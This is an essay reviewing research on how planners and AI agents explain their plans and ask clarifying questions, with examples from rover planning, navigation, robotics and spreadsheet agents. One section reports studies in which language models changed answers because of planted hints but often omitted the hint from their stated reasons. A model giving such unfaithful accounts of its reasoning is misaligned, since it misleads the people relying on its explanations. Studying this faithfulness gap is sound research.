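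The first of the features in use is a shared model of the information. The planner, the coordinators and the players all worked with the same object, an assignment of two people to a numbered target, so when a coordinator changed an assignment, it changed for everyone. But the free-text instructions in the second version had no connection to the planner's records. Fischer and colleagues also recommend consistent representations, so that the target on the coordinator's map, the entry in the task panel and the marker on the player's phone clearly refer to the same thing. Their third recommendation of this kind is that the interface should only allow well-formed edits. This kept the coordinators from pairing the wrong roles or giving somebody two tasks, but it did not prevent the deadly plan.

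The screen gave the coordinators and the planner the same assignments, positions and responses, but it left out the planner's reasons and the coordinator's strategy, which is where they disagreed. The episodes therefore suggest a narrower claim than Fischer and colleagues make when they write that the shared information on the screen "forms the common ground" between the two.

One of their untested proposals is to make future actions visible. The planner looked several steps ahead but displayed only the next assignment. The coordinators also thought ahead, as with target 36, but had to remember their plans until a team came free. If each side could record its later steps where the other could see them, they might discover a conflict before anyone started walking.

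They also propose that the planner show its reasoning and comment on changes people make to its plans. For instance, it might simulate the coordinator's edited plan and warn that two players would probably enter the cloud. But a coordinator with eight players cannot read a justification for every assignment, and Fischer and colleagues leave open how to show the reasoning without overwhelming him. A warning that appears only when the simulation predicts harm would take less reading than explanations that are always shown, and it would have appeared at the right moment in the third episode.

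The two earlier papers differ on how much the players' interface should explain. Ramchurn and colleagues praise the simple choice between accepting and rejecting, because people under pressure handled it better than open-ended messages. Jiang and colleagues, who studied the same trial, point out that the players misunderstood what rejecting did, and argue that designers must weigh simplicity against clarity. Relabelling might satisfy both, since two buttons reading "keep my current task" and "not this target" would have let AW express what he meant without extra reading.

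Jiang and colleagues also recommend that a planner that must break up a pair give both members new tasks at the same time, as happened when AW and HB parted amicably. They also suggest that the interface show how a rejection will affect the others before the player commits to it.

The last issue is acknowledgement, which the researchers had asked for since the version without a planner but never fully obtained. Even with the improved phone app, 8 of the 39 approved assignments got no complete response. A silent player may be running, out of signal, or unaware of the message. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner treat silence as a known unknown and estimate the probability that the player will agree. The planner received every player's position throughout the game, so it could have raised that estimate whenever a pair started to walk towards its target.

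## Why hidden reasons for a plan undermine shared understanding

A plan usually lists actions without the reasons for them. The AtomicOrchid coordinator therefore had to guess the planner's reasons when he overrode it, and the same problem arises in much smaller plans. Suppose a driver is delivering a parcel across town, and her navigation software recommends road B. She normally takes road A, which is quicker. The instruction "take road B" leaves out four pieces of information she could use.

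When a planner's reasons are hidden, people can't see its model of the world, among other things. Suppose navigation software gives a driver a route that avoids road A. The software may have a report of a crash on A, or it may have an old map on which A doesn't exist. She should follow the instruction in the first case and ignore it in the second, but it looks the same in both, so she can't tell whether the software is wrong or she is missing information.

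She also can't see the software's objective. She cares about time, but it may be minimising fuel or tolls. If so, telling it that A is quicker won't correct the plan, and she can't predict what it will recommend tomorrow.

When a planner doesn't disclose the alternatives it rejected, its human partner can't tell whether suggesting another option would help. Suggesting option A wastes her effort if the planner has already timed A and found it slower, but that suggestion is the most useful thing she can offer if the planner never considered A.

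Finally, the choice of road may depend on later steps in the plan. Road B might run past a depot where the software will tell her to collect a second parcel. If she switches to road A on her own judgement, she disrupts a step she has never seen.

### Plans that Mars rover operators could not defend

NASA met these problems in 2004, after landing the rovers Spirit and Opportunity on Mars. Each Martian day, scientists asked for more observations than a rover had the time and power to make. An operator used a program called MAPGEN to turn the requests into a schedule that obeyed the safety rules. The cycle on the ground, from analysing the previous day's data to sending commands, had to fit into 19.5 hours. The operator presented the schedule at an approval meeting, where scientists and engineers criticised it. The operator had to be able to explain the schedule and sign it off.

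MAPGEN had a "plan all" command that scheduled everything at once. Its developers, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that the command worked well and came close to the largest possible number of observations. Operators rarely used it. The schedules had no intuitive structure, so operators struggled to explain them at the meeting. The schedules were also often poor by standards nobody had encoded, such as the scientists' preferences about which observations to lose first. An operator who doesn't understand a schedule is less likely to notice such faults.

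Operators preferred a command that added a few chosen requests to the existing schedule. Repeating it produced much the same schedule as "plan all", but operators could follow each addition and adjust it before making the next. MAPGEN also kept each new version as close as possible to the previous one, so that a small edit did not rearrange the whole day.

When an activity would not fit, MAPGEN could display a minimal set of conflicting constraints. This helped operators who were editing a handful of constraints by hand, but during planning the set could contain hundreds, and only the developers used it, for debugging. Part of the difficulty came from the planner's arbitrary decisions. If two activities must not overlap, the planner has to put one first, and that choice, which the operator never made, may later block a third activity.

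Bresina and colleagues shortened these reports, typically by a factor of ten, by combining the constraints that an operator should already know. This also made the planner's hidden ordering decisions easier to see. They call the need for better explanations, especially of why the planner could not do something, the "clearest lesson" of the project. Their account is based on watching operators at work, and they do not report how often misunderstandings occurred. Despite these problems, MAPGEN was still producing the rovers' daily plans more than two years into the mission, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*.

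### Explanation as a difference between two models

The shortened reports depended on a guess about what the operator already knew. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned that idea into a formal theory. Most earlier systems explained a plan in terms of the planner's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a soliloquy and argue that an explanation should instead change the listener's model, but no more than necessary.

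They write M_R for the planner's model (R stands for robot) and M_H for the person's. Each model is a task description of the kind that a classical planner takes in, with a cost for every action. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and it is infinite if π does not reach the goal in that model. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The planner proposes a plan π* that is optimal in its own model:

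C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R)

The plan puzzles the person if her model contains something cheaper:

C(π*, M_H) > C*(M_H)

A complete explanation is a set E of corrections to her model, all taken from the planner's, that removes the puzzle:

C(π*, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

Model reconciliation means finding a set of facts to tell a person so that the plan then looks as good to her as any she could find herself.

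In the driver's case, suppose her model and the planner's differ in four facts. Both have road B at 14 minutes.

| Fact | Driver's model | Planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Time on road A | 10 minutes | 30 minutes, because of a crash |
| Filling station on road B | Open | Shut |
| Time on road C | 20 minutes | 12 minutes, because of a new bypass |
| Road C today | Open | Closed for a cycle race |

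The planner chooses B because A takes 30 minutes and C is closed, but the driver expects A. The software could tell her all four facts, but most of them would be irrelevant. If it mentioned only the facts about B, she would learn about the filling station but still think A was four minutes faster. Telling her only about the crash is enough, because she would then think A takes 30 minutes, B takes 14 and C still takes 20, which makes B the best choice. Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest sufficient set of facts a minimally complete explanation.

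Such an explanation can stop working if the driver later hears about the bypass, because C then appears to take 12 minutes and B looks wrong again until she learns about the race. An explanation that still works whatever other true facts she learns would have to mention both the crash and the race. Chakraborti and colleagues call this property monotonicity, and it requires her to take in one more fact.

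A Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this would see the tuck in its plan as pointless. Her model of the robot lacks three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Learning the first is enough to justify the plan to her. But if she then learns the second without the third, the plan seems to be missing a step to lower the torso.

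To find the smallest explanation, their algorithm starts from the person's model and adds corrections one at a time, solving the planning problem again after each to check whether the proposed plan is now the best. Four differences between the models give 16 possible explanations and twenty give more than a million, so the algorithm first tries facts about actions in the proposed plan or in the plan the person expects. The method also assumes that the software has a copy of the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the software. That is reasonable for a choice between three roads, but the method would not have helped a MAPGEN operator much, because nobody can work out the best schedule for a Mars rover in their head, even with accurate facts.

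*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), by the same group, tested the theory on people. First, 22 students acted as a robot in a collapsed building and justified twelve routes each by correcting a teammate's outdated map. The twelve students who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference between the maps. The ten who also had to be brief mostly marked the smallest set of differences that justified the route. So people can produce minimal explanations, but they usually don't unless they have a reason to be brief.

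Then 27 participants took the other role and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or just a workable one. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly. The published comparison covers only people who had received some explanation, so it can't show how well they would have judged without one. The robot's map was also always the accurate one, so participants could safely believe the robot.

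A planner can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan closer to what the person expects, which researchers call an explicable plan. For the driver, that would be road A, which takes 16 minutes longer. In the 2018 study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to justify. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and the route that the person expected had a cost of 16 and needed none. Participants still asked for an explanation of the expected route about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged cautious play, and to the effort of checking a route.

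An explicable plan is sensible when it is only slightly worse than the best plan or there is no time to talk. But the person's model and the agent's still differ as much as before. The driver who follows A without an explanation may not learn of the crash until she reaches it, after planning the rest of her morning around a ten-minute trip.

### When the person knows something the planner does not

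Suppose a burst water main has closed road B, and the driver walked past it an hour ago. The planner has no record of the closure and still recommends B. Model reconciliation as defined above makes matters worse, because it treats every difference between the two models as the driver's mistake and takes all corrections from the planner's model. To make B look best, the software has to tell her about the crash on A and also tell her, wrongly, that B is open.

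The driver and the planner both have to explain their reasons. If the driver reports the burst main and the planner reports the crash and the cycle race, they can see that A is the only open road and that it will take 30 minutes. She wanted that road in the first place, but she needs to leave 20 minutes earlier than she had thought.

Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person might respond by changing the robot's model, but they don't develop the idea. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) develops it as a dialogue that either side can start. The person interrupts in words, or the robot asks when it sees her do something that contradicts its expectations. The second trigger matters because people often act on a fact without thinking to mention it. For example, a driver who turns away from B gives the software evidence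 that something is wrong there. The version of the proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) covers only cases where both models are correct but incomplete, so pooling the facts always helps.

Some real disagreements between people and robots involve false beliefs. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model compares her question with the robot's records. It checks, in order, whether the object is in the robot's database, whether the action is in fact possible now, whether the robot has located the object in the room, and whether a condition for the action is missing.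 The system gives the first mismatch as the explanation. It does not need to store a copy of the user's mental model, because her question reveals the relevant part.

When a robot explains why it cannot do something, the user can correct it. If the robot reports that it cannot open the microwave because the door is already open, the user can answer that the door is closed, and the system overwrites its record. If the robot has failed to see a green mug, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view or add the mug to its records. The user cannot fix every problem this way, since a robot that has never learned to cut an apple needs an expert's help.

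When the user and the planner disagree, Besch and colleagues let the user's word prevail. This suits a person looking at a microwave from a metre away, but it suits the driver less well if he believes road B is closed and engineers reopened it ten minutes ago. A planner that records when and how each side learned a fact has a better basis for deciding which to believe, and it can show the driver "closed at 8:05, according to you" beside a newer report.

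### "Why not road A?"

Model reconciliation explains a plan by comparing it with every other possible plan, but people usually want a narrower explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people automatically generated plans in three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and about 90 per cent of the 168 were contrastive, meaning that they compared part of the plan with an alternative. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan at all. Another 35 asked why the planner had used one action instead of another.

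When a driver asks why the planner chose road B over road A, Krarup and colleagues have the planner find a new plan that must use A. The screen then shows both plans with their travel times, 14 minutes for B and 30 for A. The driver can add more constraints until she is satisfied. The method doesn't need a copy of her own model of the problem, and it works with planners that cannot guarantee the best plan.

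Questioning a plan can also expose the planner's mistakes. Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 questions about standard test problems. The planner failed to find a constrained plan in the time allowed for 86 of them, but for most of the others it needed only seconds longer than for the original problem. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals. Planners often settle for a good plan because searching for the best would take too long, and a question can steer the search toward a better one. So a person who suspects a plan is poor may be right even when she and the planner agree about all the facts.

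In a second study, 20 volunteers questioned a warehouse plan. Ten saw the original and the alternative with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw the two plans without highlights. When asked whether the explanations were satisfying, the first group typically answered "somewhat agree" and the second "neutral". The difference was statistically significant, but the study measured satisfaction and did not test whether the volunteers understood the plan better. Some wanted more than a comparison, such as the logic behind a particular action. The driver can guess from "A takes 30 minutes" that something has happened on A, but she needs to hear about the crash to judge whether the figure is out of date.

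*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a web tool that applies the same question-and-replan method to hybrid problems, which mix discrete actions with continuously changing quantities.

Software can also run the comparison without waiting for a question, as the AtomicOrchid researchers proposed for their coordinators' edits. When the driver drags her route from B to A, the software can replan with her edit as a constraint and comment, "16 minutes longer because of a crash reported at 7:40". She may withdraw the edit, or reply that she has just driven along A and it's clear. If the comment gave only the extra minutes, she would have to guess which response was right.

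The MAPGEN developers list questions that operators would have liked to ask, including what the operators would need to remove to make room for another image. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes exact answers to such questions. It calculates the smallest sets of goals that cannot all succeed together, and the smallest sets whose removal would make the rest possible. If a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to an evening match, the conflict is between dinner and the match, and dropping either one resolves it. If she asks how she can find time to cook, the system answers that she would have to miss the match.

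In the user study, 131 people planned an afternoon with 19 possible goals and 224 such conflicts among them. Half asked for explanations by choosing questions from a fixed list and got standard phrases in reply. The other half could type freely to a language model, which translated between them and the algorithm. In 15 minutes the two groups did almost equally well, scoring 20.8 points with the language model and 20.5 without it, out of a possible 27. The language-model group asked fewer questions, 11.4 on average against 22.8, and found the explanations significantly more helpful. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but this might just be because keener participants did both.

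A free-form conversation made the reasons for a plan more pleasant to access but did not make the plans measurably better. The study could not show how much the explanations themselves contributed, because every participant had them. Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because earlier work had found that explanations of this kind help.

### When a language model writes the reasons

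In that system, the language model only translated, while an exact algorithm found the conflicts. In many agents, a language model writes both the plan and the reasons for it. A search algorithm's explanation comes from the same model of the task as its plan, whereas a language model generates its rationale as additional text and can produce a sensible reason for a plan that it chose for a different one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that a persuasive rationale need not reflect the computation behind an answer.

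To test whether a model reports what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint attached, for example that an expert favours option C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint presumably had an effect, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

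In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Faithfulness depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's or an authority's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time on average. These hints are worrying for joint planning because, if the driver mentions that she likes road A, a model may switch to A and give the traffic as its reason.

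Young also searched for keywords in the models' private reasoning and in their final answers. The hints appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but a simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a person who sees only the final answer usually misses the hints' influence.

These percentages depend on the method used to mark the cases. Young had earlier applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases and obtained overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The questions also came from exams, and a planted hint is an artificial kind of influence. The results show that a stated reason can omit what changed the answer, but they don't show how often this happens in travel plans or work schedules.

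Another approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer follows. *RFEval* (2026) does this by inserting altered reasoning into a model's output, and counts the reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the final answer and has a causal influence on it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies a similar test to agents. It contradicts one step of an agent's reasoning, lets the agent continue and compares the two answers with the score

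φ = 1 − S(a, a′)

where S measures how similar the original answer a is to the new answer a′. A score near zero means that the answer stayed the same although the reasoning had changed, which the method flags as a violation. For the driver, the test would replace "A has a crash" with "A is clear". If the agent still recommends B, the crash was probably not the reason. It could still have been one of several sufficient reasons, so a low score is a cause for further questions and not a proof of invention.

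An agent's written reasoning can influence its next action and still be a poor guide to why it took that action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied agents that move around simple grid worlds described in text. When the researchers copied the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the agent to choose, its action followed the copied text. However, changes in the beliefs that the agents reported did not consistently explain changes in the actions they preferred.

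A designer can rely less on the language model's explanation and more on what other software can check. A validator can test whether each action's conditions hold, and a search algorithm can compare the plan with alternatives. The driver can also test a reason herself by telling the planner to assume that A is clear and seeing whether the plan changes. These checks establish whether the reason supports the plan, which is often all she needs, but they don't reveal what happened inside the language model or whether the agent will carry out the plan.

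### Overload and unwarranted trust

A common objection to explaining plans is that the reader is busy. The hundreds of constraints in a MAPGEN report support this objection, and so does the students' habit of marking every difference on the map. A minimal explanation only partly answers it, because several explanations may tie for the shortest and people don't value them equally, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field. A driver would probably rather hear about the crash than about an obscure regulation, even though each is a single fact.

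The content of an explanation matters as well as its length. For *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), researchers showed people a dialogue in which one speaker explains why the other's suggestion for a delivery plan won't work. About three quarters of the 60 valid responses favoured explanations that named a necessary subgoal the suggestion made unreachable, and 44 per cent also wanted an example of a failed plan. The participants were judging somebody else's conversation, but their preferences fit the MAPGEN developers' belief that "why not" matters most.

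Explaining only on request also saves reading. In Fouilhé and colleagues' study, half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. But the person then has to know what to ask. Many people in the pilot study struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggested ones, which made up 62 per cent of the questions that the language-model group asked. A driver who doesn't know that road A has a crash may never ask about it, particularly if the software recommends a road that she likes. Software should therefore volunteer a reason when the plan is likely to surprise her, for instance when it departs from her usual route.

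The other objection is that explanations make people trust plans they should reject. In the 2018 map study, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but the robot never gave them a bad plan. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) included bad plans. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Plans from a classical planner were always right, and plans from GPT-4o, a language model, were right half the time. With explanations, people on average judged 1.76 of two language-model plans correctly, compared with 1.52 without. Their trust in the planner did not change significantly.

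The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one began by stating whether the plan was correct. Participants who received explanations read this verdict before deciding, while those without explanations decided before they learned the result. The improvement shows that people can use a reliable verdict, but not how they would respond to a language model's own defence of a faulty plan.

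In another condition, people could pick a step from which the language model would rewrite its plan. Their trust after the exercise averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the basic version, while their accuracy was 1.38, compared with 1.52. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan must be better, even though the same model had produced it.

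These risks are a reason to count a statement as an explanation only if the driver can check it. "Road B best meets your needs" invites her trust but gives her nothing to check. If the agent says "A crash at the bridge has slowed road A to 30 minutes, reported at 7:40," she can find out whether that is true by looking at the bridge or listening to the radio.

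## Questions and confirmations before work begins

Many differences between a planner's model and a person's come from the request itself, before there is any plan to explain. Suppose a man asks a spreadsheet agent for a household budget. He doesn't say whether the columns should stand for weeks or months, whose income to count, or whether to include debt repayments, so the agent has to decide. If it picks months and one income, nothing in the finished sheet marks these as guesses. He will probably notice a missing salary immediately, but the monthly columns may not bother him until he tries to enter his weekly pay.

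*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, takes well-specified problems and makes each one ambiguous by leaving out the goal or premises, or by using ambiguous terms. The budget request has all three faults. The man hasn't said whether he wants to save money or see where it goes, he hasn't given his income, and it's unclear whether "household" includes a daughter at university.

An agent planning a budget can ask the user whether it should be weekly or monthly. It can restate the request as "a monthly budget with one income" and wait for the user to correct it. Or it can write the plan without asking and list "assumed: monthly" in it. Reading a listed assumption takes the user less effort than answering a question, but silence is weaker evidence of what the user wants than a reply.

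People often combine a restatement with a question. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) includes an exchange from a puzzle in which three directors, who each see a different side of a Lego model, tell a builder how to copy it. One director confirms that a block is yellow. The builder repeats this, then asks whether another block is green. A different director says the bottom one is green, and the builder starts taking blocks off to correct it.

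### When a question is worth its cost

Horvitz gave a rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the user has a particular goal, given what the software has observed. Each option has one utility (a number for how good the outcome is for the user) if she has the goal and another if she doesn't. The expected utility of an option is then

p × u(option, goal) + (1 − p) × u(option, no goal)

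and the software should choose the option for which this is highest.

Horvitz leaves the utilities to the designer or the user, so the following numbers are only an illustration. The traveller to Lyon asked for a way to get there on Friday, and the agent wonders whether she also wants a return ticket for Sunday. Buying a ticket that she wants is worth 100, and buying one that she doesn't want is worth −100. Asking first is worth 80 if she wants the ticket, because she gets it after an interruption, and −10 if the question was needless. Doing nothing is worth 0 in both cases. So:

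Buy: 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

Ask: 80p − 10(1 − p) = 90p − 10

Do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when 90p > 10, or p > 0.11. Buying is better than asking when 110p > 90, or p > 0.82. If the ticket is expensive and non-refundable, so that a wrong purchase is worth −1000, the value of buying becomes 1100p − 1000, and the agent should buy without asking only when p > 0.98.

| Probability that she wants the ticket | Do nothing | Ask | Buy, refundable | Buy, non-refundable |
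|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **0** | −5.5 | −90 | −945 |
| 0.50 | 0 | **35** | 0 | −450 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 71 | **80** | −10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 79.1 | **98** | **89** |

An agent that is 90 per cent confident should buy a refundable ticket immediately but ask before buying a non-refundable one. An agent that used the same confidence threshold for every action would get one of these cases wrong.

The utilities also change with circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that inaction does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. The threshold for asking a question changes too. If a needless question does 40 units of harm instead of 10, the agent should stay silent up to p = 0.33. LookOut, Horvitz's calendar assistant, let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds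 directly. Because users preferred to finish reading an email before being offered help, it also waited before offering, and waited longer for longer emails.

The rule is only as good as the estimate of p. LookOut estimated p with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. Software can also estimate p from a person's actions. *An Integrated Architecture for Common Ground in Collaboration* (Geib, George and colleagues, 2022) uses a program that lists possible explanations of those actions and gives each a probability. To find how likely the person is to be pursuing a particular plan, the program adds up the probabilities of the explanations that include that plan and divides by the total for all explanations.

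In one of Geib and colleagues' search-and-rescue examples, a player asks someone to move the victim in Room 23, and another player picks the victim up. An assistant should conclude that the second player has accepted the request and tell him where to take the victim, without asking what he is doing. The researchers want a system to ask only about "a genuine ambiguity that matters". Their software is a proof of concept, and they have not yet measured its performance in a full application.

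Horvitz's rule covers a single goal, but a plan leaves dozens of details open, and the agent has to choose which to ask about. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the best result the agent can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now:

V(question) = E[ max over plans of U, given the answer ] − max over plans of E[U]

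where U is the user's utility and E is an expected value, which in the first term also averages over the possible answers.

Suppose the railway cancels the traveller's train, and the agent can book a cheap one that arrives at 21:40 or a more expensive one that arrives at 18:50. The agent estimates a 40 per cent chance that she has plans for the evening. The cheap train is worth 100 if she has no plans and −100 if she does, and the expensive one is worth 80 either way. Without asking, the agent should book the expensive train, because the cheap one is worth only 20 on average. If it asks, it can book the cheap train when she is free and the expensive one when she isn't, which is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92 on average. Asking therefore adds 12, and the agent should ask if interrupting her would lose less value than that. A question about her favourite seat is worth nothing here, because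 no answer would change the choice of train.

### How often language models ask

Language models have tended to answer where a person would have asked a question. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people acting as teachers, emotional supporters or persuaders. For each of the expert's turns, the model was given the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version of the turn. Its turns were 77.5 per cent less likely than the experts' to contain a grounding act, meaning a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8 per cent of their turns, compared with 0.6 per cent for the model. The model never asked for clarification in the emotional support conversations.

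Shaikh and colleagues also found that preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards replies that people rate highly, reduced grounding acts. When they instead prompted the model to improve its grounding, it overshot, asking follow-up questions in 42 per cent of its emotional support turns, compared with 28 per cent for the human supporters.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label turns in logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and compared them with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6 per cent of their turns, while the chatbots did so in 2 per cent. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did.

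The first comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets chatbots against their users, and people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. Chatbots and human assistants differed more clearly in what happened next. Users corrected a chatbot's misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns, but a human assistant's in only 3 per cent. Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. This suggests that the chatbots covered several interpretations with a long answer and left users to find the part they needed. The tasks in the two sets differed, though, so some of the extra corrections may reflect harder requests.

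Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In the ChatGPT logs, 12 per cent of users' first replies signalled a misunderstanding. After one such signal, the chance of another in the next reply was 30 per cent. An early question might have prevented the later misunderstandings, but some requests are hard to satisfy, and those would produce the same pattern.

To test whether models ask questions at the right moments, Shaikh and colleagues assembled 1,740 opening requests from the ChatGPT logs. They sorted the requests by whether the assistant should clarify, follow up or simply answer, using a small model they had trained to predict how the user would continue. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23 per cent accuracy, below the 33 per cent expected from random choice. They were right 96 per cent of the time when a request needed no question, and 2 per cent when it did.

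Adding an instruction to ask, but only in cases where the small model predicted trouble, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54 per cent. This probably overstates the benefit, since the researchers built the test with the same kind of predictor. The predictor was only modestly better than chance.

Vague requests are normal for agents that write software. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares the information that an agent gathers before coding with a checked list of what the job requires. Claude Code captured 79.7 per cent of the points about where to make a change, 64.5 per cent of those about how to make it, and 41.6 per cent of those about constraints and checking the result. The coding agents Codex and OpenCode scored lower, but the three categories ranked in the same order. All three agents captured the purpose and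 scope of the request best. They were therefore most likely to be guessing about technical details, and a client who doesn't read code is unlikely to notice those guesses in a plan.

Other benchmarks let the agent ask questions. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), an agent receives vague requirements and can ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user, who answers from a fixed set of hidden requirements. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 100 software projects with incomplete client requirements. It scores clarification separately from whether the program passes its acceptance tests. This matters because an agent can ask the right question and then ignore the answer, or guess correctly without asking.

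Language models can do much worse on a task when they have to communicate, even if no information is hidden. VanderHoeven and colleagues had language models play the Lego puzzle. A single builder that could see every side of the model finished 92 to 93 per cent of the structure. When three directors, who could all see every side, had to instruct the builder, the group finished 40 to 46 per cent. The lone builder also received a list of legal moves, so communication probably accounts for less of the gap than these figures suggest.

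### Training models to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore reward a model separately for when it asks and how it asks. The reward for when it asks comes at the end and depends on whether the request really was ambiguous. A question earns credit for how it is asked only if the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer.

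A model trained on examples of good questions can still ask poor ones. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model learned from 3,000 examples of software requests with details removed, paired with questions about the missing details. Afterwards, it often asked for information already in the request or asked generic questions that would fit any request. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to correct both problems.

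M R and colleagues tested a trained model both in simulation and with people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A second language model, playing the user, had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, received a reward for each missing detail that appeared in its final description.

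When allowed one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent. Without questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 per cent respectively, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. But when the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

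Seventy-six people each described six photographs, three with each version of the model, and answered its questions for as long as they liked. The trained version's images and descriptions matched the photographs better. People answered 2.8 of its questions on average, compared with 4.9 for the untrained version, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. However, its questions and people's answers were longer, and the whole exchange averaged 267 words instead of 195.

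The model kept asking questions until the person stopped it, so the lower count means people chose to stop sooner. M R and colleagues suggest that users stop when they feel they have said enough. People could also have tired of the longer questions, although that would not explain why their results were better.

The people in this study left out important details even though they had the photograph in front of them. Someone planning a trip or a budget has no picture to copy and may not know what they want until a question makes them think about it. M R and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not apply to goals that are uncertain or still changing.

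### Questions in a spreadsheet agent

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, studied people with open-ended goals and built a prototype Plan Mode for Microsoft's Excel Copilot, where the agent can read a workbook but not change it. It asks questions in the chat, writes a plan of at most seven steps, and starts work when the user presses a button. The agent never repeats a question. If the user leaves one unanswered and the answer matters, the agent makes an assumption and shows it in the plan.

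They compared it with Act Mode, in which the same agent starts editing immediately. Both modes used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty-four people who used spreadsheets regularly each did one task in each mode. Half created a personal budget and a schedule, while the others searched large tables for a holiday and a film. Participants had about 15 minutes per task and could take up to 20. Kumar and colleagues recorded every requirement that a participant expressed and what prompted it.

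| Average per task, except where stated | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements given in answer to a question | 44% | 3% |
| Share of requirements given after seeing the agent's edits | 14% | 41% |
| Distinct new requirements | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Added details on existing requirements | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
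| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Tokens generated by the model | 11,000 | 17,000 |

Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions. Plan Mode brought out about as many distinct requirements as Act Mode, but earlier and in more detail. In Plan Mode, people spent about a minute and a half longer, and the model generated about a third less text and code, presumably because it had less work to redo.

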